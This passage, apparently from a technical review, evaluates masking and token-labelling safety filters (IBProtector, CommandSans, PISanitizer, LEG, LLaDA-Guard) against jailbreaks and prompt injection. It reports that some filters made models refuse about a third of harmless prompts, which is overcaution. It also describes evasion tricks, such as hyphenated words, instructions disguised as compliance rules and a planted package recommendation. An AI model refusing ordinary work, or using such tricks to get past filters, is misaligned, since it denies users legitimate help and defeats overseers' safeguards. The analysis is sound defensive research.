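The experiment closest to a safety filter used HateXplain, a collection of social media posts in which people marked the evidence of hate speech. GenSPP reached an F1 score of 42.6 for the selected words, compared with 36.2 for the best competing method. For the verdicts, GenSPP scored 69.7, below that method's 73.9. A GenSPP run took about 78 minutes, compared with 4 for the other methods, and covered only posts of up to 30 tokens.

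In a harder test, Ruggeri and Signorelli started from a selector that signalled the label with the first token. GenSPP still reached 42.8, while one competitor fell from 31.2 to 7.2. The comparison favoured GenSPP, since only one selector in its starting population had this fault.

A new predictor can still learn a code, because it trains on the masks of the selector under test. On posts without hate speech, GenSPP learned to keep nothing. The predictor can then take an empty selection as a sign that the post is harmless, which is the default-class code that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. The words GenSPP kept from hateful posts matched human judgement fairly often, but no visible evidence supported its verdicts on harmless posts.

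### Choosing a safeguard for a safety filter

For a filter that reads ordinary prompts, REAL-X is the most sensible starting point. It removes the predictor's opportunity to learn a code and gives the selector a reason to keep control-flow tokens, which complement control can miss. The two could work together, with the complement predictor pushing the selector to include evidence that it would otherwise leave out, although that combination is a suggestion and not a tested design. Other filters may call for a different choice:

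| Situation | Safeguard | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts often depend on a phrase about purpose | REAL-X | More irrelevant tokens and weaker predictions from very short selections | The selector still reads the text it hides |
| A jointly trained filter leaves obvious evidence in the complement | Complement control | A third network to train and a margin to tune | Missing control-flow tokens and shortcuts from the data |
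| The predictor is a classifier that reads the verdict from the gaps | Replacement with natural text from a language model | Generating replacements for every prompt | A noisy code, or replacements that change the meaning |
| The input has fixed fields, such as account age or tool name | SUWR | Repeated passes through the selector | Missed threats if the input also includes free text |
| A large pretrained selector keeps punctuation | Noise injection | A noise level to tune and possibly lower accuracy | Position codes and the loss of words such as "not" |
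| Reviewers want evidence for and against a block | Class-wise games | Competing selectors for each class | Harmless prompts with no evidence of safety to show |
| Posts are short and training keeps settling on a poor selection | Genetic search | About 20 times the training time in the hate-speech test | Codes that a new predictor can learn |

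## Training the selector against a frozen language model

All the safeguards above train a new predictor to work with the selector. IBProtector, a jailbreak filter that Liu and colleagues presented in 2024, instead trains only the selector, against the frozen language model it protects. (This is not the team behind *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*.) IBProtector is a masking safety filter, so its results are direct evidence about such filters, unlike the results on reviews and images.

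The filter's selector is a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and a small output layer that gives each token a probability of being kept. The filter draws a mask from these probabilities, replaces each masked token with a full stop, and passes the result to the protected model. In one example, an attacker asked for guidance on causing physical harm and added gibberish that got past the model's safety training. After masking, the prompt began "Provide guidance.. to cause physical harm. others", and the model refused. Training the selector took 15 to 25 minutes, and the filter slowed replies by about 7 per cent.

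### A penalty on certainty

The design follows the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input while keeping what a prediction needs. The selector should pass on as little information about the prompt as possible, but enough for the model to give the expected response:

$$\min\ \alpha\,I(X;X_{\text{sub}})+H(Y\mid X_{\text{sub}})$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $X_{\text{sub}}$ the kept part, $I$ mutual information and $H$ entropy. $Y$ is a piece of text instead of a label: a refusal for an attack, and an ordinary answer for a harmless question. Neither quantity is practical to compute for long prompts, so Liu and colleagues train on a substitute:

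$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}+\alpha\,(\mathcal{L}_M+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$ measures how poorly the masked prompt leads to the expected response. The other two terms are penalties on the mask, with default weights of $\alpha=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$. The mask penalty compares each token's probability of staying, $\pi_t$, with a target rate $r$, which is 0.5 by default:

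$$\mathcal{L}_M=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\pi_t\ln\frac{\pi_t}{r}+(1-\pi_t)\ln\frac{1-\pi_t}{1-r}\right]$$

With the default rate, the penalty for a token that stays with probability 0.9 is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats, and it is the same for a token that stays with probability 0.1. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.

| Probability of keeping the token | Penalty in nats at a target rate of 0.5 | Penalty in nats at a target rate of 0.2 |
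|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

Liu and colleagues describe this term as limiting the number of kept tokens. It does so at a rate of 0.2, where the penalty for keeping a token with certainty is seven times the penalty for dropping one with certainty. At the default rate, it penalizes certainty regardless of how many tokens are kept. For a 200-token prompt, the weighted penalty is about 69 nats whether the selector always keeps every token or always masks every token. The penalty is zero only if the selector keeps each token with probability 0.5. A larger $\alpha$ pushes the probabilities towards 0.5, which may explain why the model answered far fewer harmless questions when Liu and colleagues raised it.

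The penalty discourages private codes to some extent, because its average value is an upper limit on the information that the mask can carry about the prompt. If attacks and harmless prompts are equally common, signalling the verdict without error takes at least 0.69 nats. Fully determining one position incurs a penalty of this size, or 0.35 nats after weighting. A code therefore increases the training loss, but the increase is small compared with the reduction that a changed response can produce.

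The remaining penalty is meant to favour unbroken phrases:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}|\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t|$$

Because the sum is divided by the prompt length, this penalty stays below 0.5 nats after weighting, however fragmented the mask is. In a 200-token prompt, one complete switch from keeping to masking adds 0.0025 nats. Liu and colleagues found that changing $\lambda$ made little difference to the defence, which is unsurprising for such a small term.

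### What the divergence term constrains

Liu and colleagues recognise that a loss based only on predicting the response can produce what they call "signaling" issues, in which the selected text looks unrealistic as an explanation. They were also concerned about the model's answers to normal questions. To address both problems, they add a divergence term to the prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}=-\sum_{t}\ln p(Y_t\mid\tilde X,Y_{<t})+\sum_{t}D_{\text{KL}}\big[f(\tilde X,Y_{<t})\,\Vert\,f(X,Y_{<t})\big]$$

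$\tilde X$ is the prompt with full stops in place of the masked tokens, $Y_t$ is a token of the expected response, $Y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before it, and $f$ gives the model's next-token probabilities. The first sum falls as the masked prompt makes the expected response more likely. The second sum, the divergence term, rises as the model's probabilities on the masked prompt move away from those on the original prompt.

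Suppose a successful jailbreak makes the model begin its reply to the original prompt with "Sure" 98 per cent of the time and with a refusal 2 per cent of the time, and a mask raises the chance of a refusal to 90 per cent. For the first word alone, the prediction loss falls by about 3.8 nats, but the divergence term adds about 3.2. The net saving of 0.6 nats still exceeds the 0.35 nats for one determined position.

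On a harmless question, both sums penalize a mask that makes a proper answer less likely. If a mask cut the chance of a proper answer from 98 to 10 per cent, the loss on the first word would rise by about 5.5 nats, compared with 2.3 without the divergence term. The term therefore strongly penalizes making harmless prompts unreadable, which would stop a selector from provoking refusals on every prompt.

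But the term compares only the model's replies, so it would add the same 3.2 nats whether the model refused because it had read "kill someone" or because the full stops had made the prompt unintelligible. A selector that damages attacks and leaves harmless prompts alone can therefore do as well on this term as one that finds the evidence. Liu and colleagues write that the modified loss avoids signaling, but none of their ablations removes the divergence term, so its effect is unknown.

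### What freezing the model prevents

A frozen language model cannot learn from patterns in which tokens the selector keeps. Freezing therefore breaks the feedback loop that turned a comma into a sign of harm, and it would also prevent the model from learning to classify an input by the position of a kept "How".

IBProtector also rules out some codes because its selector processes the prompt from left to right and bases each token's probability on only that token and the ones before it. The selector scores "How" before it has processed "kill someone", so it cannot keep the first word only in harmful prompts. It also cannot choose between "birthday poem" and "threatening letter" based on a final sentence that says which one to write. It can still signal what it has detected by keeping or dropping later tokens, such as a closing question mark.

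The word "frozen" sometimes describes only part of a model. *MaskLoRA* (Rafiuddin, 2026) presents a masking method for making language models faster. The method freezes a model's original weights but adds small trainable matrices, which it trains together with the token mask. Those matrices can adapt to the mask, so the system could still develop a private code. An operator could create the same risk by fine-tuning a protected model on prompts that the filter had already masked.

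### Searching for a refusal

The selector can still search for masks that exploit the frozen model's existing responses. Suppose it reduces "How to kill someone?" to "How" followed by four full stops. The model would not treat this as a code for harm, but it might well output an apology and a statement that the question is unclear. The loss would fall because the expected response to an attack also begins with an apology. The filter would then block the prompt because the masked version is unintelligible, and "How" would not help explain the block.

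The mask penalty does not favor keeping the real evidence. When every position is fully determined, keeping "How" and keeping "kill someone" both incur a weighted penalty of 1.73 nats, while masking each token with probability one half incurs none. A selector could therefore lower its penalty by preserving harmless prompts and randomly masking the tokens of attacks, if random damage were enough to produce refusals. This is an inference from the loss, not an observed result.

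Some of Liu and colleagues' findings show the frozen model refusing text because masking has damaged it. When they lowered the target rate, so that the filter masked more tokens, the model sometimes could not make sense of the prompts and gave replies such as "I'm sorry, but it's unclear". Fewer attacks succeeded, but the model also answered fewer harmless questions. They chose a default target rate of 0.5 partly to avoid this.

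One of their examples shows the same reaction at the default rate. An automated attack on LLaMA-2 had produced a prompt with no visible harmful request, in which a content creator asked how to reach a large audience online. The model answered the original prompt. Masking removed words including "guide" and "content", and the model then replied that the question was "not clear and could potentially be harmful". In another example, the model refused to outline "risk points", apparently because it misread "ris points", a fragment of the attacker's gibberish.

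Other examples suggest that the model refused because of the words the selector kept, as intended. Its replies to masked prompts about hacking, manipulating stock prices and stealing credit card information each named the wrongdoing, so the relevant words had reached the model and influenced its replies. But these are a few selected cases, and the model can mention a kept word even if the gaps left by masking helped trigger the refusal.

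Changing the filler gives broader evidence. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of harmless trivia questions that the model answered. The attacks come from PAIR, a method that uses one language model to rewrite a request until another complies.

| Filler | PAIR success on Vicuna-13B | Harmless questions answered by Vicuna-13B | PAIR success on LLaMA-2 | Harmless questions answered by LLaMA-2 |
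|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87.5% | 97.8% | 67.5% | 98.7% |
| Full stop | 19.2% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 97.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 16.7% | 96.1% | 10.8% | 95.7% |
| Symbol for an unknown token | 12.5% | 92.6% | 8.3% | 92.2% |
| Space | 5.8% | 92.6% | 28.3% | 97.8% |
| Random tokens | 2.5% | 89.6% | 1.7% | 67.4% |

Apart from one tie, the fillers that let fewer attacks through also led the model to answer fewer harmless questions. Random tokens stopped almost every attack on LLaMA-2, but the model left about a third of the trivia questions unanswered. Liu and colleagues suggest that random tokens make the input too unlike the model's training data. The filler therefore seems to affect how readily the model refuses any request. This effect cannot account for the whole defence, because full stops cut attacks sharply while barely changing how many trivia questions the model answered.

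Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the fillers. Their test ranked each filler across all the measures together, which obscures the trade-off. Random tokens had the best average rank despite their effect on harmless questions.

The selector's choice of tokens matters, as well as the damage that masking does to the prompt. SmoothLLM, a defence that alters characters at random, still let 68.3 per cent of PAIR attacks through on Vicuna-13B when it used a single altered copy of each prompt. A selector trained with Vicuna-13B also reduced attacks on models it had not trained with, including GPT-4. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the selector passes on harmful information that other models can recognise. The transfer is good evidence against a code that only one model understands, but weaker evidence against the possibility that masking works by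 confusing the model, since many models may react to broken text in similar ways. The SmoothLLM result doesn't settle the matter either, because SmoothLLM damages prompts differently. The informative comparison would use random masks with the same number of full stops as the selector's.

In other systems, changing only the input has made an unchanged model refuse much more often. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), adding a prompt that primed a model to refuse raised its refusal rate on 100 harmless requests from 8 to 39 per cent. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) describes ImageProtector, which uses optimisation to find small changes to a photograph that make models likely to refuse questions about it. Refusal triggers may be harder for a mask selector to construct, because it can only choose which words to replace, whereas an image can be slightly changed in many more ways.

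### Results in 2024 and afterwards

The original tests covered Vicuna-13B and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, both 2023 models now far behind the best available. Besides PAIR, Liu and colleagues used GCG, an attack that searches for a suffix of seemingly meaningless tokens. They tested each attack with 120 prompts based on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and used 230 trivia questions to check for unnecessary refusals.

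On Vicuna-13B, IBProtector cut the success rate of PAIR from 87.5 to 19.2 per cent and that of GCG from 82.5 to 1.7 per cent. The share of harmless questions answered fell only from 97.8 to 96.5 per cent, a difference of three questions. A defence that had a language model summarise each prompt did nearly as well on Vicuna-13B, where PAIR succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time and GCG 1.7 per cent. But on LLaMA-2, PAIR succeeded 40.8 per cent of the time against the summarising defence and 16.7 per cent against IBProtector.

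The defence also reduced the success rate of attacks it was not trained on. For a mixture of three other jailbreak methods, the rate fell from 88.6 to 18.9 per cent on Vicuna-13B and from 29.0 to 0.7 per cent on LLaMA-2.

In a more demanding test, PAIR could keep adapting its prompts to the filter for up to 20 rounds, with three variants in each. It succeeded in 52 per cent of 50 cases on Vicuna-13B, compared with 92 per cent without a filter. On LLaMA-2, it succeeded in 36 per cent of cases with the filter and 52 per cent without. The filter also increased the average length of attacks on Vicuna-13B from 6.1 rounds to 15.6.

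These success rates do not show why the model refused. Liu and colleagues detected refusals with a list of phrases that included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so "I'm sorry, but it's unclear" counted as a successful defence. They also had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5. The average for PAIR on Vicuna-13B fell from 3.0 to 1.5, which confirms that the replies became safer but does not distinguish an informed refusal from a confused one. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in prompt-injection tests, where a model may appear secure because it has suppressed text that it should have processed as data.

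A later evaluation found many more unnecessary refusals. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared IBProtector with several other defences, including its own. The harmless sample contained 2,000 prompts from three collections, covering instructions, conversations and trivia.

| Evaluation | Model | PAIR success, without and with the filter | GCG success, without and with the filter | Harmless prompts refused, without and with the filter |
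|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | 87.5% → 19.2% | 82.5% → 1.7% | 2.2% → 3.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA-2 7B | 67.5% → 16.7% | 27.5% → 0.8% | 1.3% → 3.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 67.3% → 31.7% | 81.7% → 17.3% | 0.5% → 33.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-2 7B | 26.0% → 3.0% | 44.0% → 1.0% | 0.9% → 33.5% |

With IBProtector in place, each model refused a third of ordinary harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 15.8 to 87.8 per cent on LLaMA-2 and from 5.3 to 68.8 per cent on Vicuna-7B. If the selector highlighted alarming words, that could explain the OR-Bench result, but it would less easily explain why the models refused so many ordinary prompts. A plausible cause of those refusals is that the models could not interpret the damaged text.

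The comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues used different prompts and judged refusals differently, and they were promoting a rival defence. They also say they included only defences trained without jailbreak examples, but IBProtector's published recipe uses 800, so their copy may have been trained differently. Even so, the gap between 3 and 33 per cent on LLaMA-2 is large enough that an operator should not rely on the original figure.

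### Training responses and checks on the mask

The training data may explain part of that gap. Liu and colleagues used 400 PAIR attacks, 400 GCG attacks and 400 trivia questions. Many of the attacks they print open with a role, such as "You are a skilled hacker", or with a command. Trivia questions look different, so a selector could learn to recognise their format and leave them readable without learning much about harm. It might then damage harmless instructions, which look more like the attacks. No experiment has tested this explanation.

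Liu and colleagues do not explain in the appendix how they chose or wrote the expected response for each training prompt. Their diagrams show refusals that open with "I'm sorry, but" or "I apologize" and a normal answer that opens with "Okay, here". The wording matters because it determines which tokens are worth keeping. If every refusal were the same stock sentence, any mask that made the model apologise would work. A refusal that went on to say "Fraud is a serious crime" would reward the selector for keeping "fraud", because that token would make the sentence easier for the model to predict. One refusal in their diagrams mentions fraud, but it illustrates a reply from the protected model and may not resemble the training responses.

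In the appendices, Liu and colleagues compared masked prompts with the originals using METEOR and BERTScore, two measures of text similarity. Both gave scores above 0.75, about the same as for prompts with a random 10 per cent masked, so the filter had preserved much of the original text. But similarity scores do not measure faithfulness, because they cannot establish that the preserved words caused the refusal. A prompt could score well after losing the few words that made it dangerous. A more direct test of faithfulness would have been to check whether the pattern of full stops alone predicts the reply.

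They also tried 100 harmless questions containing "bad" words and reported that most filters had no significant effect on the answers. The printed examples, such as a complaint about procrastination, contain mild swearing and do not resemble dangerous requests. Harmless questions with words like "kill" or "bomb" would have been a harder test of whether the selector preserved enough context.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that refusals depend mainly on the protected model, so a model with better safety training should recognise the highlighted danger more reliably. They warn that the fillers may make the input unfamiliar to other models. Training also requires access to the protected model's gradients and a shared tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For closed models, they propose rewarding the selector for how closely the model's reply matches the expected response, but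 they did not test this. That reward would still favour any mask that produced the right refusal. They also concede that people may find the kept fragments hard to understand, which makes the fragments less useful to a reviewer deciding whether a block was justified.

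## Training the selector on token labels

IBProtector's selector gains whenever the protected model refuses an attack, whatever caused the refusal. Token labels remove that incentive, because the selector's loss then depends only on how well it reproduces marks made in advance:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t w_{z_t}\log p(z_t\mid x)$$

Here $z_t$ is the label on token $t$, $p(z_t\mid x)$ is the probability that the selector gives to that label after reading the text $x$, and $w_{z_t}$ is a weight that compensates for the rarity of one kind of label. Suppose a comma is labelled "keep", but the selector gives a 90 per cent probability to dropping it as a signal of harm. The unweighted loss on that token is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. It would be 0.11 if the selector gave the same probability to keeping the comma. No other term in the loss falls to offset the increase, so using such a code can only raise the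 loss. The remaining difficulty is that somebody has to label the tokens in thousands of texts.

### Labels from ordinary instructions

CommandSans deletes instructions addressed to AI systems from tool outputs without having to decide which ones are malicious. Das and colleagues apply the computer security principle that data should not contain executable instructions, and they treat tool outputs such as emails and web pages as data. This approach also makes training data easier to find, because ordinary instructions to AI systems are plentiful and realistic attacks are scarce.

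Das and colleagues took 2,000 texts from BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, and 2,000 from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers. None of the texts was malicious. GPT-4 put tags around each instruction to an AI. They prompted it to tag commands, rules for an assistant's behaviour and instructions for using tools, but not sentences addressed to people or quoted examples of prompts. A manual check of 100 samples per run found that GPT-4 had mislabelled fewer than 5 per cent on average. For a second version, CommandSans*, they added 5,431 synthetic tool outputs containing attack prompts to the training data. GPT-4 again tagged only the instructions.

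The selector is a version of XLM-RoBERTa, a small language model that classifies tokens and cannot follow instructions. GPT-4 would have been a risky choice for the deployed filter because, when an email told it to skip everything between certain tags, it returned the injected instruction unmarked.

Das and colleagues tested whether finer labels improve a selector. Their attack prompts each had a single label for the whole prompt. They trained one selector to mark every token of an attack prompt, and another to mark only the parts that GPT-4 had tagged as instructions. On tool outputs from AgentDojo, a test of AI agents that handle email, banking and travel, the finer labels raised the share of instruction tokens found from 55.2 to 95.0 per cent, and precision from 78.3 to 94.1 per cent. On outputs from a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the overall F1 score barely changed. GPT-4 had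 also labelled the test outputs, which favours the selector trained on its labels.

### Security and usefulness of CommandSans

The full AgentDojo test measured whether an agent carried out an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool output. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against agents running on three models from 2024 and 2025.

| Agent's model | No filter | Filter trained on whole-prompt labels | CommandSans | CommandSans* |
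|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 21.9% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.9% | 2.5% | 0.8% |

A detector that blocked the agent whenever it suspected an attack stopped every attack, but the agents then completed fewer than 10 per cent of their tasks. CommandSans deletes the suspect tokens and lets the agent continue. When there was no attack, the filter changed the share of completed tasks from 69.1 to 74.2 per cent for GPT-4o, from 88.7 to 84.5 for Claude and from 79.4 to 68.0 for Gemini. Das and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as insignificant. Gemini's drop amounts to 11 of the 97 tasks. Swings of that size may be chance, since GPT-4o gained 10 tasks with the filter trained on whole-prompt labels.

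Das and colleagues also used data from AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench to compare versions during development, so BIPIA is a cleaner test. It hides varied instructions in emails, tables, news and code. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time without a filter, 13.8 per cent with CommandSans and 26.5 per cent with CommandSans*, so the extra attack examples made the filter worse here. The filter trained on whole-prompt labels lowered the rate only to 56.5 per cent. On questions about code, CommandSans lowered the rate only from 35.5 to 35.0 per cent. It removed the malicious instructions but left the malicious code beside them, because code is not an instruction to an AI.

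Human experts then attacked an email agent, knowing everything about its design except the filter's trained weights. The interface showed them which parts of their emails the filter had deleted. Attacks succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 34.4 per cent without the filter. Some attackers broke up words with punctuation, as in "se-nd". Das and colleagues trained CommandSans* to resist this trick after the contest, so its lower rate of 1.7 per cent was not measured against new attacks designed to defeat it.

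Only one of the 360 submissions succeeded in a different way. Das and colleagues describe it as presenting the instruction as a third party's compliance rules, but the email they print is still labeled an important instruction to the email agent. Its unusual layout, with system tags and tool parameters, may therefore have mattered as much as the rewording.

A selector can achieve a low attack success rate without finding the whole attack. On text from this contest, CommandSans marked only 41 per cent of the tokens that GPT-4 labelled as part of an instruction. Deleting a fragment is often enough to break an instruction, just as damage to a prompt could account for some of IBProtector's refusals. Unlike IBProtector's training, however, CommandSans's training did not reward damage to text outside the instructions, and 97.5 per cent of the tokens it marked belonged to an instruction.

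### Locating an injection by attention

CommandSans detects instructions by their wording. Two other filters instead use a language model's attention, which is the set of weights that determine how strongly each input token influences an output token.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, use neither token labels nor training. They give an existing model, Llama 3.1, the suspect document and tell it to do anything the document says. The model generates one token, and the filter measures how much attention that token pays to each token of the document:

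$$s_k=\max_l\ \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_k^{lh}$$

Here $a_k^{lh}$ is the attention to token $k$ from head $h$ in layer $l$, and $H$ is the number of heads in a layer. Taking the maximum over layers stops the uninformative layers from diluting the signal. The filter smooths these scores along the text, groups neighbouring peaks and deletes the strongest group if its highest score exceeds 0.01. It repeats this up to five times in case the document contains several injections. Injected instructions that a model is more likely to obey also tend to attract more attention, so an attacker who makes an injection more effective tends to make it easier to detect.

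In long documents, PISanitizer deleted 90 per cent of the injected tokens, and 80 per cent of the tokens it deleted were injected. It deleted less than one token on average from clean documents. On a question-answering task, it reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 66 to 1 per cent. Geng and colleagues designed six attacks to evade the filter, and none succeeded more than 4 per cent of the time.

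PISanitizer's weakness is that models also attend to legitimate instructions. On AgentDojo without attacks, it lowered GPT-4o's task score from 0.82 to 0.71. Geng and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 cases it harmed depended on an instruction in the document, such as a request to pay a bill by bank transfer. CommandSans's labels can in principle exempt such a request if it addresses a person, whereas PISanitizer prompts its model to obey every instruction, whoever it addresses.

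The other filter, Rennervate, uses the protected model's own attention while that model responds to the user's actual request. In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a small detector on the attention from up to the first 32 response tokens to each input token. The detector learns which response tokens and attention heads are informative, then classifies each input token. Labelling the tokens required no judgement about meaning, because Zhong and colleagues inserted the attacks into clean texts themselves and knew where each one began and ended.

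Rennervate cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent on held-out texts from the same collection. The injected tasks in this collection were simple questions, such as naming the first month of the year. In harder tests, the attack also supplied material for the injected task, such as two sentences to compare. The detector sometimes left that material in the text, and in one test attacks on Llama 3 still succeeded 23.9 per cent of the time.

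Leftover material can also spoil the user's task. In a grammar-correction test, an automated judge preferred responses based on the cleaned text only 2 to 17 per cent of the time, whereas a filter that did no damage would score about 50. Zhong and colleagues found that scores rose to around 20 per cent when attacks contained only an instruction, so leftovers explain part of the loss. One wrongly deleted token can also ruin a grammar correction.

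| Filter | Signal that locates injected tokens | Source of token labels | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommandSans | The wording of an instruction to an AI | GPT-4's tags | Leaves malicious code |
| PISanitizer | Attention from a model told to obey the document | None | Deletes legitimate instructions |
| Rennervate | Attention from the protected model as it responds | Known positions of inserted attacks | Leaves material supplied with the instruction |

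None of these selectors is trained jointly with the model that reads the cleaned text, so the two have no chance to develop a private code. The attention filters need access to a model's weights. Geng and colleagues handle this by running an open model in front of closed ones such as GPT-5, and Zhong and colleagues suggest the same for users who can reach a model only through an interface.

### A verdict that can ignore the highlight

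LEG, the guardrail by Islam and Surdeanu, uses token labels to explain a verdict instead of to delete text. One encoder reads the full prompt and produces a vector $h_i$ for each token. Two classifiers then use those vectors:

$$v=\sum_i\alpha_ih_i,\qquad \hat y=\text{softmax}(W_pv+b_p),\qquad \hat z_i=\text{softmax}(W_th_i+b_t)$$

The verdict $\hat y$ comes from $v$, an average over every token in the prompt, weighted by learned weights $\alpha_i$. Each highlight $\hat z_i$ comes from that token's own vector. $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters. Unlike the mask in a masking filter, $\hat z$ is not an input to $\hat y$, so the highlights cannot pass coded information to the verdict.

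For the same reason, the design does not guarantee that the highlights explain the verdict. LEG could classify the earlier question about the Iranian army as unsafe because of the nationality but highlight "weapons". The word classifier is trained to reproduce reasons that another model judged convincing, so training rewards a plausible highlight even when the verdict is based on something else. The shared encoder may make the highlights more likely to reflect the basis for the verdict, but it does not ensure that they do.

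The word labels came from GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu asked it why each prompt was safe, then why the same prompt was unsafe, and kept its answers only if it reached the correct verdict both times. The words it cited both times became the label. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, these were "hack" and "steal personal data". About two thirds of the prompts in two datasets, and 86 per cent in another, received word labels. The model learned only the verdict from the rest. Those prompts are probably more ambiguous, since a leading question could change GPT-4o-mini's verdict on them, so the word classifier has the fewest labels where the evidence is hardest to identify.

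The largest version of LEG reached word-level F1 scores of 79.6 on AEGIS2.0, 75.8 on WildGuardMix and 66.0 on ToxicChat, three collections of safe and unsafe prompts. A classifier trained on the word labels alone scored 69.5, 70.4 and 45.5, so also learning the verdict helped LEG find the words. But these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's word labels. When Islam and Surdeanu had one person mark 50 prompts from each dataset, LEG scored 66.1, 58.4 and 50.4 against those marks.

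In a separate test, Islam and Surdeanu masked the one, two or three words that LEG had most confidently marked as unsafe, then had it classify the prompt again. The table gives the F1 score for detecting unsafe prompts for the largest version of LEG, trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Full prompt | One word masked | Two words masked | Three words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 50.3 | 37.8 |
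| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| ToxicChat | 79.8 | 70.9 | 63.2 | 56.8 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the explanations are faithful. The AEGIS2.0 result is good evidence that the verdict depends on the highlighted words in that dataset. On WildGuardMix, however, LEG still detected most unsafe prompts after the three strongest words were removed, so much of the evidence was in the rest of the prompt. The experiment had no control that removed random words, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing any words at all. It also didn't test whether the highlighted words would be enough on their own.

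### Scoring every token under both labels

LLaDA-Guard, the guard model that Lek and colleagues propose in *Safety Reconstructed*, spreads the training signal over every token without needing token labels. It builds on LLaDA, a language model that learns to fill in masked tokens from the text on both sides. The guard hides a random part of a prompt and estimates how well the model can restore it, first with the label "safe" and then with the label "unsafe":

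$$s=\log p(x\mid\text{unsafe})-\log p(x\mid\text{safe})$$

A positive score means the prompt fits the "unsafe" label better. By default, the guard averages over three random masks per label, each hiding 15 per cent of the tokens. Training rewards both a correct verdict and accurate restoration of the hidden tokens under the true label. No network chooses the masks, so their pattern cannot encode a verdict. An ordinary guard can base its verdict on one alarming phrase, but this score also depends on how well each label accounts for the rest of the prompt.

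The reported effect on over-blocking is encouraging. LLaDA-Guard correctly classified 87.9 per cent of PHTest, the set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, 8 points more than the largest Qwen3Guard and 11 more than WildGuard, both of which detected harm about as well. Llama Guard 3 did better on PHTest, but its average F1 across six benchmarks with both safe and unsafe texts was 78.1, against 84.9 for LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections, but Qwen3Guard and WildGuard raised only five each.

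It is less certain that scoring every token caused the improvement. Lek and colleagues also had the same trained model classify each text directly, and scoring the whole text raised F1 by an average of four points over this. They did not include PHTest in this comparison, so the lower over-blocking could instead come from the underlying model or its training data. Scoring the whole text also takes more computation, because the model scores each text several times under both labels.

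### What token labels leave unsolved

A selector trained on labels will reproduce their consistent errors. Islam and Surdeanu found that GPT-4o-mini agreed only moderately with their human annotator. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.44 and 0.55. Most disagreements were about where a phrase ended. For example, GPT-4o-mini often marked "kill" where the person marked "kill someone".

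That difference can be serious for a mask that keeps evidence, because "kill" alone could come from a threat or a question about a computer process. If the labelling model tends to leave out decisive context, as Llama 3 did with Puli and colleagues' film reviews, a selector can learn directly from the labels to omit control-flow tokens, even without collusion.

The labelling model and method also make a large difference. Islam and Surdeanu trained another version of LEG on words that three smaller open models had all labelled unsafe. The largest LEG model's F1 scores against the human marks were 14 to 24 points lower with these labels. A labelling model's systematic errors may be harder to detect when the same model also labels the test set, as with CommandSans's development data.

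LEG's loss adds a further bias towards a word's usual meaning. If "kill" appears in 90 unsafe contexts and 10 safe ones, its polarity score is (90 − 10)/100, or 0.8. The loss for missing a harmful "kill" can then be up to 1.8 times the ordinary loss, while a false alarm on a harmless "kill" gets no extra weight. The adjustment helped in 17 of 24 tests on datasets that LEG had not trained on, but it gives the least weight to the exceptions that a filter most needs to learn. The largest LEG's false alarm rate on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words, ranged from 1.6 to 22.0 per cent depending on its training data.

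Some harm does not belong to any particular token. In an example from Geng and colleagues, an attacker plants a statement in a document that a package called MalHttp is the best for reading web pages. An assistant may then recommend MalHttp, although the document contains no instruction to remove and every word is ordinary.

Rewriting experiments suggest how often harm extends beyond a few words. Lek and colleagues used LLaDA-Guard to find the tokens that contributed most to an unsafe score and replaced them with safer text. When they used the largest editing allowance, Qwen3Guard accepted 99 per cent of the rewritten prompts from XSTest but only 17 per cent of those from OpenAI's moderation dataset. Longer texts or poor replacements could explain part of the gap.

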